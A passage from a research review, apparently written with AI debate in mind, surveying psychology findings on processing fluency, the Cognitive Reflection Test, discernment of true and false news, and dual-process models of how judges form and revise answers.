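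According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a photo makes the meaning of a claim easier to process. A photo of a thermometer makes it easier to imagine the liquid metal inside, whether the claim says the metal is mercury or magnesium. The 2012 experiments fit this explanation because a verbal description raised belief about as much as a photo did. A debater limited to text might therefore get the same benefit from a vivid but irrelevant description.

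The effect of photos has replicated better than the effects of contrast or concrete wording, but Newman co-authored much of this work, so a preregistered test by an unconnected team would add more than another study from the same group. Participants also made rapid judgments about things most people don't know, so a judge who has time to ask what a picture proves may be harder to sway.

### Accents and noise

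A foreign accent can also make a claim harder to process. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010), listeners rated trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar argued that the cause was processing difficulty rather than prejudice about what foreigners know, because they had told listeners that the speakers were only reciting what a native speaker had written. When listeners learned where their difficulty came from, they corrected for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

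Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, tried to extend this result but could not reproduce it. In their closest replication, 65 students rated the truth of statements spoken by native speakers of English, Brazilian Portuguese and Korean, and the ratings did not depend on the speaker. They also added background noise to a native speaker's recordings. Other listeners confirmed that more noise generally made the recordings harder to understand, but it had no reliable effect on truth ratings. The noise experiments had only 26, 12 and 13 participants, so they could have missed a small effect.

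A further experiment checked that the accented speech was difficult. On a scale from 1 to 7, listeners rated the difficulty of accented product reviews at 3.54 and of native ones at 1.05. Another 60 students heard such reviews and estimated what each product should cost. They gave much higher estimates after positive reviews than after negative ones, so they were paying attention, but the accent made no difference. This result bears on Lev-Ari and Keysar's claim only if ease affects judgments of price and truth in the same way.

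A later study by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) found that British listeners believed Polish-accented speakers less, and that previous exposure to the accent changed this effect. *Effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments of Polish-accented English* (2024) reports a preregistered close replication, which found that neither accent nor exposure affected comprehension or belief. Because listeners understood the accented speakers just as well, the replication provides little evidence about speech that is hard to follow, but it is evidence against the idea that an accent regularly makes a speaker less credible.

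### Why faster reading may leave belief unchanged

Clear print makes a claim seem truer only if the reader processes it faster, feels that ease, and takes the feeling as a sign of truth. Aktepe and Heck confirmed only the first step, that people read faster. Their participants may have saved a fraction of a second without feeling any difference, or they may have felt it and attributed it to the colour of the text, which they could easily see.

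Following work by Whittlesea in 1993, psychologists also distinguish perceptual fluency, which is ease in taking in a stimulus's physical form, such as the letters on a screen, from conceptual fluency, which is ease in grasping its meaning. The word "boat" is easy to grasp after "The stormy seas tossed the", even in faint print. In Whittlesea's experiments, a helpful sentence like this influenced judgments about the meanings of words, but visual clarity did so only when participants were told that appearance was relevant.

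Vogel and colleagues tested whether truth judgments follow the same pattern. Participants read 28 trivia statements and then rated 56, half of which paraphrased the earlier ones to repeat their meaning but not their appearance. Half of the 56 had high contrast and half had low contrast. In the first experiment, some of the 264 participants rated how true the statements were and others rated how pretty they looked. In the second, 102 people rated some statements for truth and others for looks, and learned which rating to give only after each statement had disappeared. The table shows how much repeated meaning and high contrast each raised the ratings on six-point scales.

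| Rating | Repeated meaning | High contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Looks, first experiment | No reliable effect | 1.00 |
| Looks, second experiment | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Repetition affected judgments of truth more than colour contrast did, but contrast had a far larger effect on ratings of looks. Participants in the second experiment did not know whether they would need the content or the colour, so they could not have ignored either in advance. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell different sources of ease apart and rely on the one that seems relevant. People may simply like strong colours, so the ratings of looks are weaker evidence that participants felt the text was easy to read. Even so, the contrast was obvious to them and barely influenced their judgments of truth.

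These results conflict with an influential claim in Alter and Oppenheimer's 2009 review that "fluency exerts the same influence on judgments independently of how it is generated." Unkelbach's third experiment seemed to support this claim, because participants who had learned to distrust high-contrast statements later distrusted repeated ones too.

Silva and colleagues repeated the training but then varied contrast and repetition together. Participants distrusted high-contrast statements but still believed repeated ones more. In another experiment, with 45 students, the link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the training used repetition instead of colour. Silva and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of hearing true things repeated has strengthened that link. People may treat sources of ease as interchangeable when only one is present, but they can tell them apart when both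 are.

This weakens one argument for the fluency account of repetition. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, for instance, cites the experiments on readable print and on accents as support for that account. If those effects are tiny or absent, much of repetition's influence may come from something that clear print lacks, such as familiarity or stronger links between ideas. A narrower fluency account, limited to how easily people grasp a claim's meaning, could still be right and would also explain the effect of photographs.

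### What a debater could gain

A debater can gain almost nothing from colour contrast, because its effect is doubtful and whoever runs the debate can print both sides in the same type. Accents don't arise in written debates, and the evidence that they matter in spoken ones is weak. Rewriting an argument in concrete terms may make it clearer, but there is little reason to expect that alone to make the judge believe it more.

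Pictures and memorable phrasing are more promising. An irrelevant photo or description could make a claim more believable when the judge knows nothing about the subject, and a rhyme could do the same for a claim too vague to check. An opponent can point out that the picture proves nothing or that the rhyme only sounds good. The studies of rhyme suggest that such a warning would reduce the effect, though nobody in these experiments argued the other side.

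Honest and dishonest debaters can both use these techniques. A photo of the test kit works equally well with the claim that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease and the claim that it means a 9% chance. Surface features would favour falsehood only if false answers were easier to illustrate or to put into a catchy phrase. The experiments don't test this, because they attach the same photo or rhyme to claims regardless of which answer it would accompany in a real argument.

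## Cognitive reflection and the pull of the first answer

Even if typefaces and rhymes don't help a debater, the debater can still defend the answer that the judge thinks of first. A lure is a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and seems right, such as 90% in the medical test problem. Cognitive reflection is the disposition to check and override a lure. Researchers usually measure it with a few short problems, and have compared people's scores with their judgments of news, conspiracy theories and repeated statements.

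### Frederick's three problems

Frederick (2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. Its three problems require little mathematics, and their solutions are easy to understand once explained.

| Problem | Lure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Together, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars. The bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
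| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? | 24 days | 47 days |

In the widget problem, each machine takes five minutes to make one widget, no matter how many machines are running. In the lily pad problem, the patch doubles in size on the last day, so it covered half the lake the day before.

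To solve the bat-and-ball problem, let *x* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1, and the two prices must add up to 1.10:

$$x+(x+1)=1.10\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2x=0.10\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Most people who answer "10 cents" seem to subtract $1 from $1.10. The correct solution starts with the same subtraction and then halves the result.

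Frederick gives several reasons to think that "10 cents" comes to mind first even for people who go on to answer correctly. Some participants had crossed out "10 cents" and written "5 cents" next to it, and none had done the opposite. Participants who answered "10 cents" guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer. People also did much better when the numbers did not suggest a quick answer, as in a version where a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

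Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people in 35 studies, and they solved 1.24 of the three problems on average. A third of them solved none, 28% solved one, 23% solved two and 17% solved all three. Averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most participants were students, many of them at selective universities, so the general public would probably score lower.

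### What a wrong answer can show

In 2005, Frederick thought that a wrong answer showed that the person hadn't checked it. Nearly everyone who avoided "10 cents" gave the right answer, so noticing the error seemed to be enough to solve the problem.

Weak numeracy is another possible cause of low CRT scores. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that the problems require calculation as well as checking. Someone might suspect that "10 cents" is wrong but be unable to work out the right price. A low score would then reflect mathematical skill as much as a habit of accepting first answers.

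Researchers disagree about how much the test measures mathematical ability. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* found that CRT scores predicted reasoning errors even after accounting for cognitive ability, and argued that the test captures an unwillingness to make a mental effort that intelligence tests do not measure. But when researchers later compared CRT problems with ordinary mathematics problems, they found that how well a problem predicted people's choices and reasoning depended on how well it measured mathematical ability, not on whether it had a lure.

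Correct answers are also ambiguous evidence of reflection. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Byrd reports research in which people thought aloud while taking reflection tests. Depending on the problem, between 20% and 80% of correct responses showed no sign of reflection, and the bat-and-ball problem was at the high end. Some people may have known a method or seen the answer at once.

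People can also check the lure and wrongly conclude that it is right. Meyer and Frederick found evidence of this in a 2023 paper that reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem. The blog post *Now here's a tour de force for ya* (2024) praises the paper for its obsessive attention to a single phenomenon.

Meyer describes one experiment in *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where he works. The researchers told one group that a bat cost 100 dollars and a ball 10 dollars. A second group worked out the prices from a version of the bat-and-ball problem with larger sums, and most of them gave those same prices. The researchers then asked both groups whether the prices differed by 100 dollars. Hardly anyone who had been told the prices thought they did, but three-quarters of the people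 who had produced those prices themselves thought so.

Poor arithmetic can't explain that gap, because the first group did the same subtraction almost without error. The second group had already settled on an answer that required a difference of 100 dollars, and this seems to have distorted their check. Something similar could happen with the medical test. A judge who believes a positive result means a 90% chance of disease might check by asking whether the test detects 90% of cases. It does, so the judge would become more confident in the wrong answer.

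### Warnings, hints and the answer itself

If people simply forget to check, a reminder should help. Meyer and Frederick tried reminders of increasing strength, and the blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes their results at length.

| What participants received | Number of participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning, such as that many people miss the problem | 3,219 in five studies | With the simplest warning, 23% correct, against 13% without one |
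| A hint that 10 cents is not the answer | 7,766 in eight studies | 16 to 23 percentage points more correct answers |
| A request to consider the correct answer | 2,002 | 31% correct |
| The correct answer and an instruction to enter it | 1,001 | 77% correct |

The effect of warnings ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17. The hint helped more, but in some studies most people still failed. Meyer and Frederick call people "careless" if they first answer "10" but correct themselves after the hint, and "hopeless" if they can't or won't find the right answer even then. According to Byrd, nearly half of the online participants were "hopeless". This undermines Frederick's earlier view that catching the error is as good as solving the problem.

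Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) gives the wording of the last two versions, which used prices of 110 and 100 dollars. One asked people to consider whether the answer could be 5 dollars before they responded. The other stated that the answer was 5 dollars and asked people to enter 5. The post says that it would have been good to see a version that paid for correct answers, since some participants may have been joking, but that joking probably doesn't explain the results.

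The last version also gives a rough idea of how many participants were not reading carefully. Copying a 5 requires no reasoning, yet 23% failed to do it. Some may have distrusted the instruction, but others had probably stopped reading. Inattention must therefore explain some of the errors in the other versions too, but it can't explain all of them, because 69% of people still answered wrongly when asked to consider the correct answer.

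Meyer and Frederick suggest that people do check, but only approximately. Let *T* be the total price and *D* the difference between the two prices. Subtraction gives *T* − *D* for the ball and leaves *D* for the bat. The difference between these prices falls short of the required one by

$$D-\big[D-(T-D)\big]=T-D$$

In the original problem the shortfall is only 10 cents out of a dollar, so a rough check may miss it. If the bat instead cost only 10 cents more than the ball, subtraction would give 1 dollar for the ball and 10 cents for the bat, which is obviously wrong because the bat should cost more. As Meyer and Frederick reduced the difference between the prices, people slowed down, and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57%. A falsehood that is nearly right may therefore be harder to dislodge than one that is far off, provided the judge can tell how far off a claim is.

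These experiments resemble a debate in which the honest debater says "that's wrong, consider this answer instead" without explaining why. A real debater could explain that 1 dollar minus 10 cents is only 90 cents, though Meyer and Frederick found that many people keep their answer even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicts it. But people checked the prices well when someone else supplied them. In a debate, the dishonest debater supplies the false answer, so a judge who has not already thought of it may examine it more fairly than these participants examined their own.

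### What the scores predict about judging news

People with higher CRT scores tend to be better at telling true news from false. *Cognitive reflection is associated with greater truth discernment for COVID-19 headlines* reports a telephone survey of 621 social media users in low- and middle-income areas of Lahore, Pakistan. Participants answered two verbal problems instead of the original test, which partly measures mathematical ability, and then judged true and false headlines about the pandemic.

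Participants with higher scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and nearly all of their advantage came from rejecting false headlines. They rated true headlines about the same as everyone else did. Nearly everyone already accepted the true headlines, which concerned familiar advice such as washing hands and wearing masks, so reflective people had little room to do better on them. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that reflection makes people reject more without making them accept more.

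Political news allows a harder test, because clever readers might use their reasoning to defend the party they favour. In *Beyond “fake news”*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) studied 1,973 Americans, some of whom judged whether headlines were accurate and unbiased. The headlines were true, false or hyperpartisan (describing real events in a misleading, one-sided way). People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from the other two kinds in most comparisons, and worse in none. They were no more likely than people with lower scores to accept false or hyperpartisan headlines that favoured their own side.

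A larger analysis by Sultan and colleagues seems to conflict with this. It combined the individual judgments of 11,561 people from 31 experiments in the United States. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled*, analytic thinkers were more discerning and more inclined to call headlines false, but they also showed more partisan bias. They had a larger gap between their belief in headlines that suited their politics and in those that did not.

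Both findings can be true, because they concern different comparisons. Suppose less analytic people believe 40% of false headlines that favour their own party and 30% of those that favour the other, while analytic people believe 30% and 10%. The analytic group has twice the partisan gap, yet it believes fewer falsehoods of both kinds. Ross and colleagues asked whether analytic people believe more of the falsehoods that suit them, while Sultan and colleagues measured the partisan gap. The larger gap still matters for a debate judge, who has to choose between two answers and may already prefer one.

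Education made no significant difference to discernment in the analysis by Sultan and colleagues. Familiarity had the strongest effect of the factors they examined. People were more likely to believe headlines they reported having seen before. This is weaker evidence that familiarity causes belief than the evidence from experiments on repetition, because people choose what they read and may think they remember a headline because they agree with it. In those experiments, having seen a headline before had only a small effect on belief.

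### Conspiracy theories and repeated claims

Reflective people are also less likely to believe conspiracy theories, although the link is modest. A meta-analysis of 145 samples puts the correlation at −0.189, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.206 to −0.172. Reflection therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in belief between people. If both measures follow bell curves, the more reflective of two randomly chosen people will believe less in conspiracy theories about 56% of the time.

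The result also holds for measures that do not involve mathematical problems. Belief in conspiracies generally correlated at −0.175 with performance tests such as the CRT and at −0.173 with questionnaires in which people described their own thinking. For specific theories, such as those about vaccines, the correlations were −0.219 and −0.146. The analysis found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

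It is harder to say whether the link reflects better discernment. On a scale that covers only conspiracy theories, someone who doubts everything gets the same low score as someone who rejects the theories for good reasons. The news studies are more informative because they include true items.

Reflection does not appear to protect people against the effect of repetition. In *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues report seven studies with 2,196 participants, and in every study repeated statements seemed truer than new ones. Three of the studies, with 1,258 participants, included a version of the CRT, and people with high scores showed about the same effect as people with low scores. The combined results were 7.81 times more likely if CRT scores were unrelated to the size of the effect than if they were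 related, given the researchers' assumptions about how strong a relationship might be. Intelligence made no detectable difference either.

One likely reason is that reflection rarely helps a person check a trivia statement. Someone who doubts "10 cents" can add up the prices, but has to know already whether *Othello* was Verdi's last opera. The statement still feels familiar, and thinking for longer does not reveal where that feeling came from. A judge chosen for high reflection might therefore be better at resisting a faulty calculation in a debate but no better at resisting a familiar falsehood.

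### Differences between people and the effect of thinking longer

These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether a judge would do better by reflecting for longer. People who do well on the CRT also tend to differ from others in mathematical skill and other abilities, and their advantage may come from what they know or can calculate. The study in Pakistan adjusted for age, gender, education and household spending, but it couldn't adjust for differences that nobody measured.

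Experiments give better evidence because they vary how much similar people can think. Ross and colleagues cite work by Bago and colleagues in which time pressure and a competing mental task made people believe more false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Deliberation reduced belief in false headlines without changing belief in true ones.

That finding shows that thinking too little can do harm, but not that more thinking always helps. Meyer told CUHK Business School that in the bat-and-ball studies, time pressure greatly reduced the share of people who found the correct answer, while encouraging people to take longer had little effect. People who already think enough gain little from an extra minute, and those who most need it may use it to defend the intuitive wrong answer.

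The study in Pakistan suggests that people believe false headlines partly because they don't stop to consider what they know, and partly because what they know is incomplete or wrong. Reflection can correct only the first problem. A debate judge, by design, knows too little to settle the question alone, so extra reflection will help mainly if the debaters have supplied something the judge can check.

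### Sceptical judges and surprising truths

Research on news shows that people are more discerning than the studies of lures and repetition might suggest. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12, 95% CI 1.01 to 1.22).

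Pfänder and Altay also found that people leaned towards disbelief: they were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, with a difference of 0.32. In an invented example, people rate headlines from 1 (completely false) to 4 (completely true), and false headlines average 1.7 while true ones average 3.0. The false headlines are then 0.7 points from the ideal rating and the true ones a full point, which is a sceptical lean because the error is larger for true headlines.

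This is good evidence that ordinary people are not hopeless judges, but judging these news items may be easier than judging a debate. The false items in the meta-analysis were stories that fact-checkers had identified as false. As Ross and colleagues observe, fabricated political news is often blatantly implausible. A reader's first guess about such stories is usually correct. A dishonest debater would instead choose a falsehood that seems plausible.

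Scepticism protects people from implausible falsehoods, but it can also lead them to reject a truth that surprises them. Bayes' rule shows how much more evidence such a truth needs. In terms of odds, it can be written as

$$\text{odds after the evidence}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a judge gives the 9% answer to the medical test problem a one-in-ten chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. The judge should think the answer more likely right than wrong only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to appear if the answer is right as if it is wrong. For a sceptical judge who accepts a claim only when it is at least 80% likely, the evidence must be at least 36 times as likely. If the claim had first seemed as likely true as false, evidence four times as likely would meet the same standard.

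Equal scepticism towards both answers in a debate would not change the winner, but people are not equally sceptical of everything. Pfänder and Altay found that people were more sceptical of news that conflicted with their politics, with a difference of 0.78, but found no evidence that they were worse at telling true from false in such news. If judges treat a surprising answer in the same way, an honest debater defending one would need stronger evidence than an opponent whose answer the judge already expected.

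## Dual-process accounts of how a judgment is formed and revised

A judge who expects the 90% answer to the medical test problem can keep it or give it up when the honest debater objects. Psychologists explain such choices with dual-process accounts, which divide thinking into fast, effortless processes and slow, effortful ones. These accounts disagree about what makes a person start thinking hard, and therefore about how much an opponent's objection can do to change a judge's mind.

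### What separates intuition from deliberation

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, treat nearly all the traits popularly attributed to intuition and deliberation as ones that often accompany that kind of thinking but do not define it. In popular descriptions, intuition is fast, unconscious, automatic and prone to bias, while deliberation is slow, conscious, controlled and usually correct.

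They keep only two defining differences. Intuition is autonomous, meaning it runs by itself once triggered, and it does not need working memory, the limited store for information a person is currently using. Deliberation needs working memory and involves what they call cognitive decoupling, which is keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. A judge who reads that the test catches nine cases in ten and thinks "90%" is not deliberating, as the judge would be when imagining 1,000 people taking the test and holding the 9 ill and 89 healthy positives in mind to compare them.

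This definition does not include speed or correctness. A doctor who has taught the problem for years may answer 9% without effort, and someone else may deliberate for ten minutes and get it wrong. Evans and Stanovich have both stopped using the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because the labels suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. They think intuition covers many different processes.

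### Three models of the sequence

In the serial model, which Evans and Stanovich favour and call default-interventionist, intuition supplies an answer first. The person then either accepts it or deliberates, and deliberation may replace it. For the medical test, 90% comes to mind first. Most people stop there to save effort, but a few work through the numbers and change their answer to 9%.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues that this model cannot explain how people know when to deliberate. If only deliberation can produce the 9% answer, a person can't notice that 90% conflicts with it until they have already deliberated. Some theorists add light monitoring for conflicts, but if that is enough to detect this one, finding the right answer did not take hard thought. De Neys concludes that a strict serial model is consistent only if people who have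 an intuitive answer never start deliberating without an outside prompt. Yet some people do solve these problems unprompted.

In the parallel model, which Sloman proposed in 1996, intuition and deliberation begin together, so no signal is needed to start deliberation. Each process works towards an answer, and the person resolves any conflict between them. De Neys objects that people would waste effort deliberating on every easy question. They would also have to either wait for deliberation to finish, which would be slow, or answer before knowing whether the two processes agreed.

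De Neys's own proposal is a model of competing intuitions. A question can bring several answers to mind, each with a certain strength, and one of them may be the answer that theorists used to credit to deliberation. If one intuition is much stronger than the rest, the person gives that answer. If two are close in strength, the person feels uncertain and begins to deliberate. He writes the uncertainty *U* as

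$$U=1-|I_1-I_2|$$

where *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub> are the strengths of the two intuitions, from 0 to 1. Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold. It then changes the strengths, and stops when *U* falls below the threshold again. The table follows an invented judge whose threshold is 0.6.

| Moment in the debate | Strength of "90%" | Strength of "9%" | *U* | Does the judge deliberate? |
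|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the honest debater speaks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| After the honest debater says only "that's wrong" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| After the honest debater counts the healthy people who test positive | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| If the judge checks the count and accepts it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Stops |
| If the judge finds a reason to keep 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Stops |

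In this model, people stop deliberating when they no longer feel torn, even if they have settled on the wrong answer. De Neys says the formula for uncertainty (*U*) is probably too simple. Two intuitions of strength 0.1 give the same maximum uncertainty as two of strength 0.9, although a conflict between weak intuitions may not seem worth deliberating about. He suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, which would give 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one, but he presents this as speculation for others to test.

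### Asking for two answers

Unlike the competing-intuitions model, the serial model predicts that people who end up with the right answer usually thought of the wrong one first. In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced a way to test this. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then showed them the problem again and let them think for as long as they liked. People spent little time rethinking and rarely changed their answers, but some might have deliberated before giving their first answer.

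Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tried to rule this out in four online experiments with 419 participants. One task, like the medical test problem, gave a clue that pointed to a rare group. For example, a study contains 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, and a person picked at random from it is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers strongly favour an engineer. The other task used syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Some conclusions were believable but didn't follow from the premises, and others followed but weren't believable.

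In one experiment, participants were only told to answer quickly. In another, they had three seconds for the first answer, about as long as a separate group had needed just to read the question and click. In a third, they had to remember a pattern of four dots, which occupied their working memory while they gave the first answer. The last combined the deadline with the memory task. The table gives the averages for problems in which the intuitive answer was wrong.

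| First answer, then final answer | Engineers and boxers | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 74.8% of the time in the engineers-and-boxers task and 87.6% of the time for syllogisms. Neither the deadline nor the dots reduced the share of answers that were right both times. People did correct wrong first answers, as the serial model predicts, but only rarely.

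Each question had only two options, so some of the quick right answers must have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that people did far better when intuition and logic agreed, which would not have happened if everyone had been guessing. In those cases, about 8% of first answers were wrong in the engineers-and-boxers task and 23% were wrong for syllogisms. If people guessed just as often when intuition and logic conflicted, lucky guesses could account for at most about a quarter of the quick right answers about engineers and boxers, but up to about half of those about syllogisms. The finding is therefore more secure for the first task. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that also cast doubt on whether people must correct a first answer to reach the right one.

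Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found in *The smart intuitor* that people with greater cognitive capacity were somewhat more likely to correct a wrong first answer (*r* = 0.22), but capacity was more closely related to getting the first answer right (*r* = 0.44). People who do well on cognitive reflection problems may therefore owe much of their success to good first guesses, and a judge chosen for a high score would not necessarily be good at abandoning a wrong first answer.

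Deliberation still makes some difference. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which limiting people's thinking lowered their accuracy across many reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. He also accepts that no experiment can prove participants did not deliberate at all, because no dual-process account states how long deliberation takes.

He suggests that adults' correct intuitions come from practice, such as using fractions and proportions since school, though he says there is little direct evidence for this. If he is right, judges' first guesses will seldom be correct on the unfamiliar technical questions for which people would most need AI debate.

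### The feeling of rightness

Thompson's experiments also led to an explanation of why people leave so many first answers unchanged. People have what she calls a feeling of rightness about an answer, an immediate sense of how likely it is to be correct. An answer that comes to mind easily feels more right, and the stronger the feeling, the less people check the answer. Processing fluency can therefore make people both more likely to believe an answer and less inclined to examine it.

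Ease here means how easily an answer comes to mind, which differs from how easy clear print is to read. Repetition could plausibly produce this kind of ease. A patient who has often heard that the test is "90% accurate" will think of 90% quickly, feel sure of it and see no need for arithmetic. Experiments on the illusory truth effect don't show this directly, because participants didn't have to produce their own answers.

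Bago and De Neys's data fit Thompson's account. Participants were very confident in the first answers they later kept, whether those answers were right or wrong. They were less confident in the answers they later changed, and they spent longer reconsidering them. Confidence therefore predicted whether people would keep an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so this relationship is only a correlation.

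People may still have some doubt about an answer that feels right. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* summarizes research in which people who gave a biased answer often sensed that something was wrong. They tend to be slower and less sure than on similar problems that have no tempting wrong answer, although De Neys notes that some studies did not find this. An opponent's objection might work by strengthening a doubt that the judge already has.

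### Deliberation that defends the first answer

A person who deliberates may look for reasons to keep their first answer instead of testing it, so thinking hard can leave them more convinced of a mistake. De Neys counts this kind of rationalization as one of the ordinary functions of deliberation, and the idea goes back at least to a 1976 paper on reasoning by Evans and Wason.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Bago and De Neys's participants had unlimited time for their final answers, yet they kept about 85% of their wrong first answers in the engineers-and-boxers task and 89% in the syllogisms. They gave these unchanged answers relatively quickly, so most of them probably kept their answers because they had not deliberated much, not because they were defending them. Meyer and Frederick provide better evidence of a biased check. They found that people misjudged a price difference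 after working out the prices themselves.

People also look for reasons to support answers that are right. In one of their two-response studies, Bago and De Neys asked participants to justify both their first answer and the one they gave after deliberating. Those whose first answer was right often struggled to explain it at first, but usually could after deliberating. Looking for reasons can therefore help a judge who starts out right, but it can do harm when the judge looks for reasons on only one side.

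A debate gives the judge reasons for both answers. This makes it harder for judges to overlook the case against their first guess, but it also means they don't have to invent a defence of that guess. A judge inclined to answer 90% can borrow the dishonest debater's argument.

### Critics of the division

Some psychologists reject the division of thinking into two kinds. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories rest on unclear concepts and too little evidence, and that the traits usually attributed to each system do not reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that people follow rules in both intuitive and deliberate judgments, so a single theory can explain both. Melnikoff and Bargh also criticized the division in their 2018 paper *The mythical number two*.

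Evans and Stanovich agree that the traits often do not occur together, but reply that this refutes only a theory that treats every trait as essential, and theirs does not. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, objects that they revive distinctions they had given up and that their model is much like the single-process theory they oppose.

Whether single-process or dual-process theorists are right matters little for a debate judge. De Neys points out that both believe some answers take more thought than others, so both have to explain what makes a person think harder.

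The commentaries on De Neys's article address his model more directly. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, argues that when researchers set one process against another, they learn little about how either works alone. Someone who chooses the boxer might have used the numbers well without the stereotype. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, dispute De Neys's claim that intuition can produce the same answers as deliberation. They see abundant evidence against it in research on how people work out what others are thinking. Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, is more sympathetic but proposes that intuition keeps deliberation going as well as starting it.

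In another commentary on De Neys's article, Ackerman and Morsanyi object that his model makes deliberation depend only on the strengths of intuitions and an unexplained threshold. They list other influences on deliberation, including instructions, time pressure, relevant knowledge, anxiety and a person's general willingness to think. Whoever runs a debate can control at least the instructions and the time.

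### Whether an objection is enough

Suppose a judge has plenty of time and will earn a bonus for the right verdict. The judge's first estimate is 90%, and the honest debater objects.

The judge has time and a bonus, which remove two common reasons for not deliberating. A strict serial model also requires an outside prompt to start correction, and the objection can be enough. The judge must then be able to follow the calculation. A judge in consultancy, who hears no opponent, might never begin the calculation.

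In the parallel model, the objection matters less because the judge is already deliberating before the honest debater speaks. The honest debater can still provide facts and steps that the judge lacks. But a consultancy judge with enough knowledge and time to do the calculation should also discover that 90% is wrong.

In the competing-intuitions model, an objection triggers deliberation only if it makes the other answer seem nearly as plausible as the first. Saying "That's wrong" may not do this, but pointing out the 89 healthy people who test positive might. De Neys's formula has no term for a bonus for accuracy, so it doesn't predict how much one would help.

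De Neys allows that surprising feedback can start deliberation. If a colleague tells you that the new employee called Sue is a man, you stop and think. But a debate judge expects the two sides to disagree, so an objection is not surprising. It is also not a reliable sign of error, because a dishonest debater will object to a true answer just as readily. If the judge had started with the correct answer, 9%, the same process could have led them to doubt it.

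Studies of feedback on the bat-and-ball problem come closest to testing a bare objection. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and De Neys (2020) gave people 15 standard and 15 control versions of the problem in three blocks. During the middle block, they told half of the participants whether their answers were correct. In a conference poster on experiments with repetition or minimal feedback of this kind, Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) report that most participants stayed biased, though some learned to solve the problems and benefited from feedback.

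People who learn to correct a wrong answer seem to learn quickly. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and de Neys (2019) gave people the bat-and-ball problem repeatedly. Most first and final answers stayed wrong, but the few people who corrected themselves then got later problems right on their first answer.

This suggests that telling people they are wrong is often not enough to get them to the right answer, even when the message comes from a researcher with no reason to lie. It doesn't settle which model is correct, because people who stayed wrong may have deliberated and still failed. A better test would compare telling judges only that they are wrong with also explaining why, and measure how long they think after each. The serial model predicts that both will make judges think for longer, whereas the competing-intuitions model predicts that the explanation will account for most of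 the increase.

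## Attempts to make people think harder: difficult typefaces and what works better

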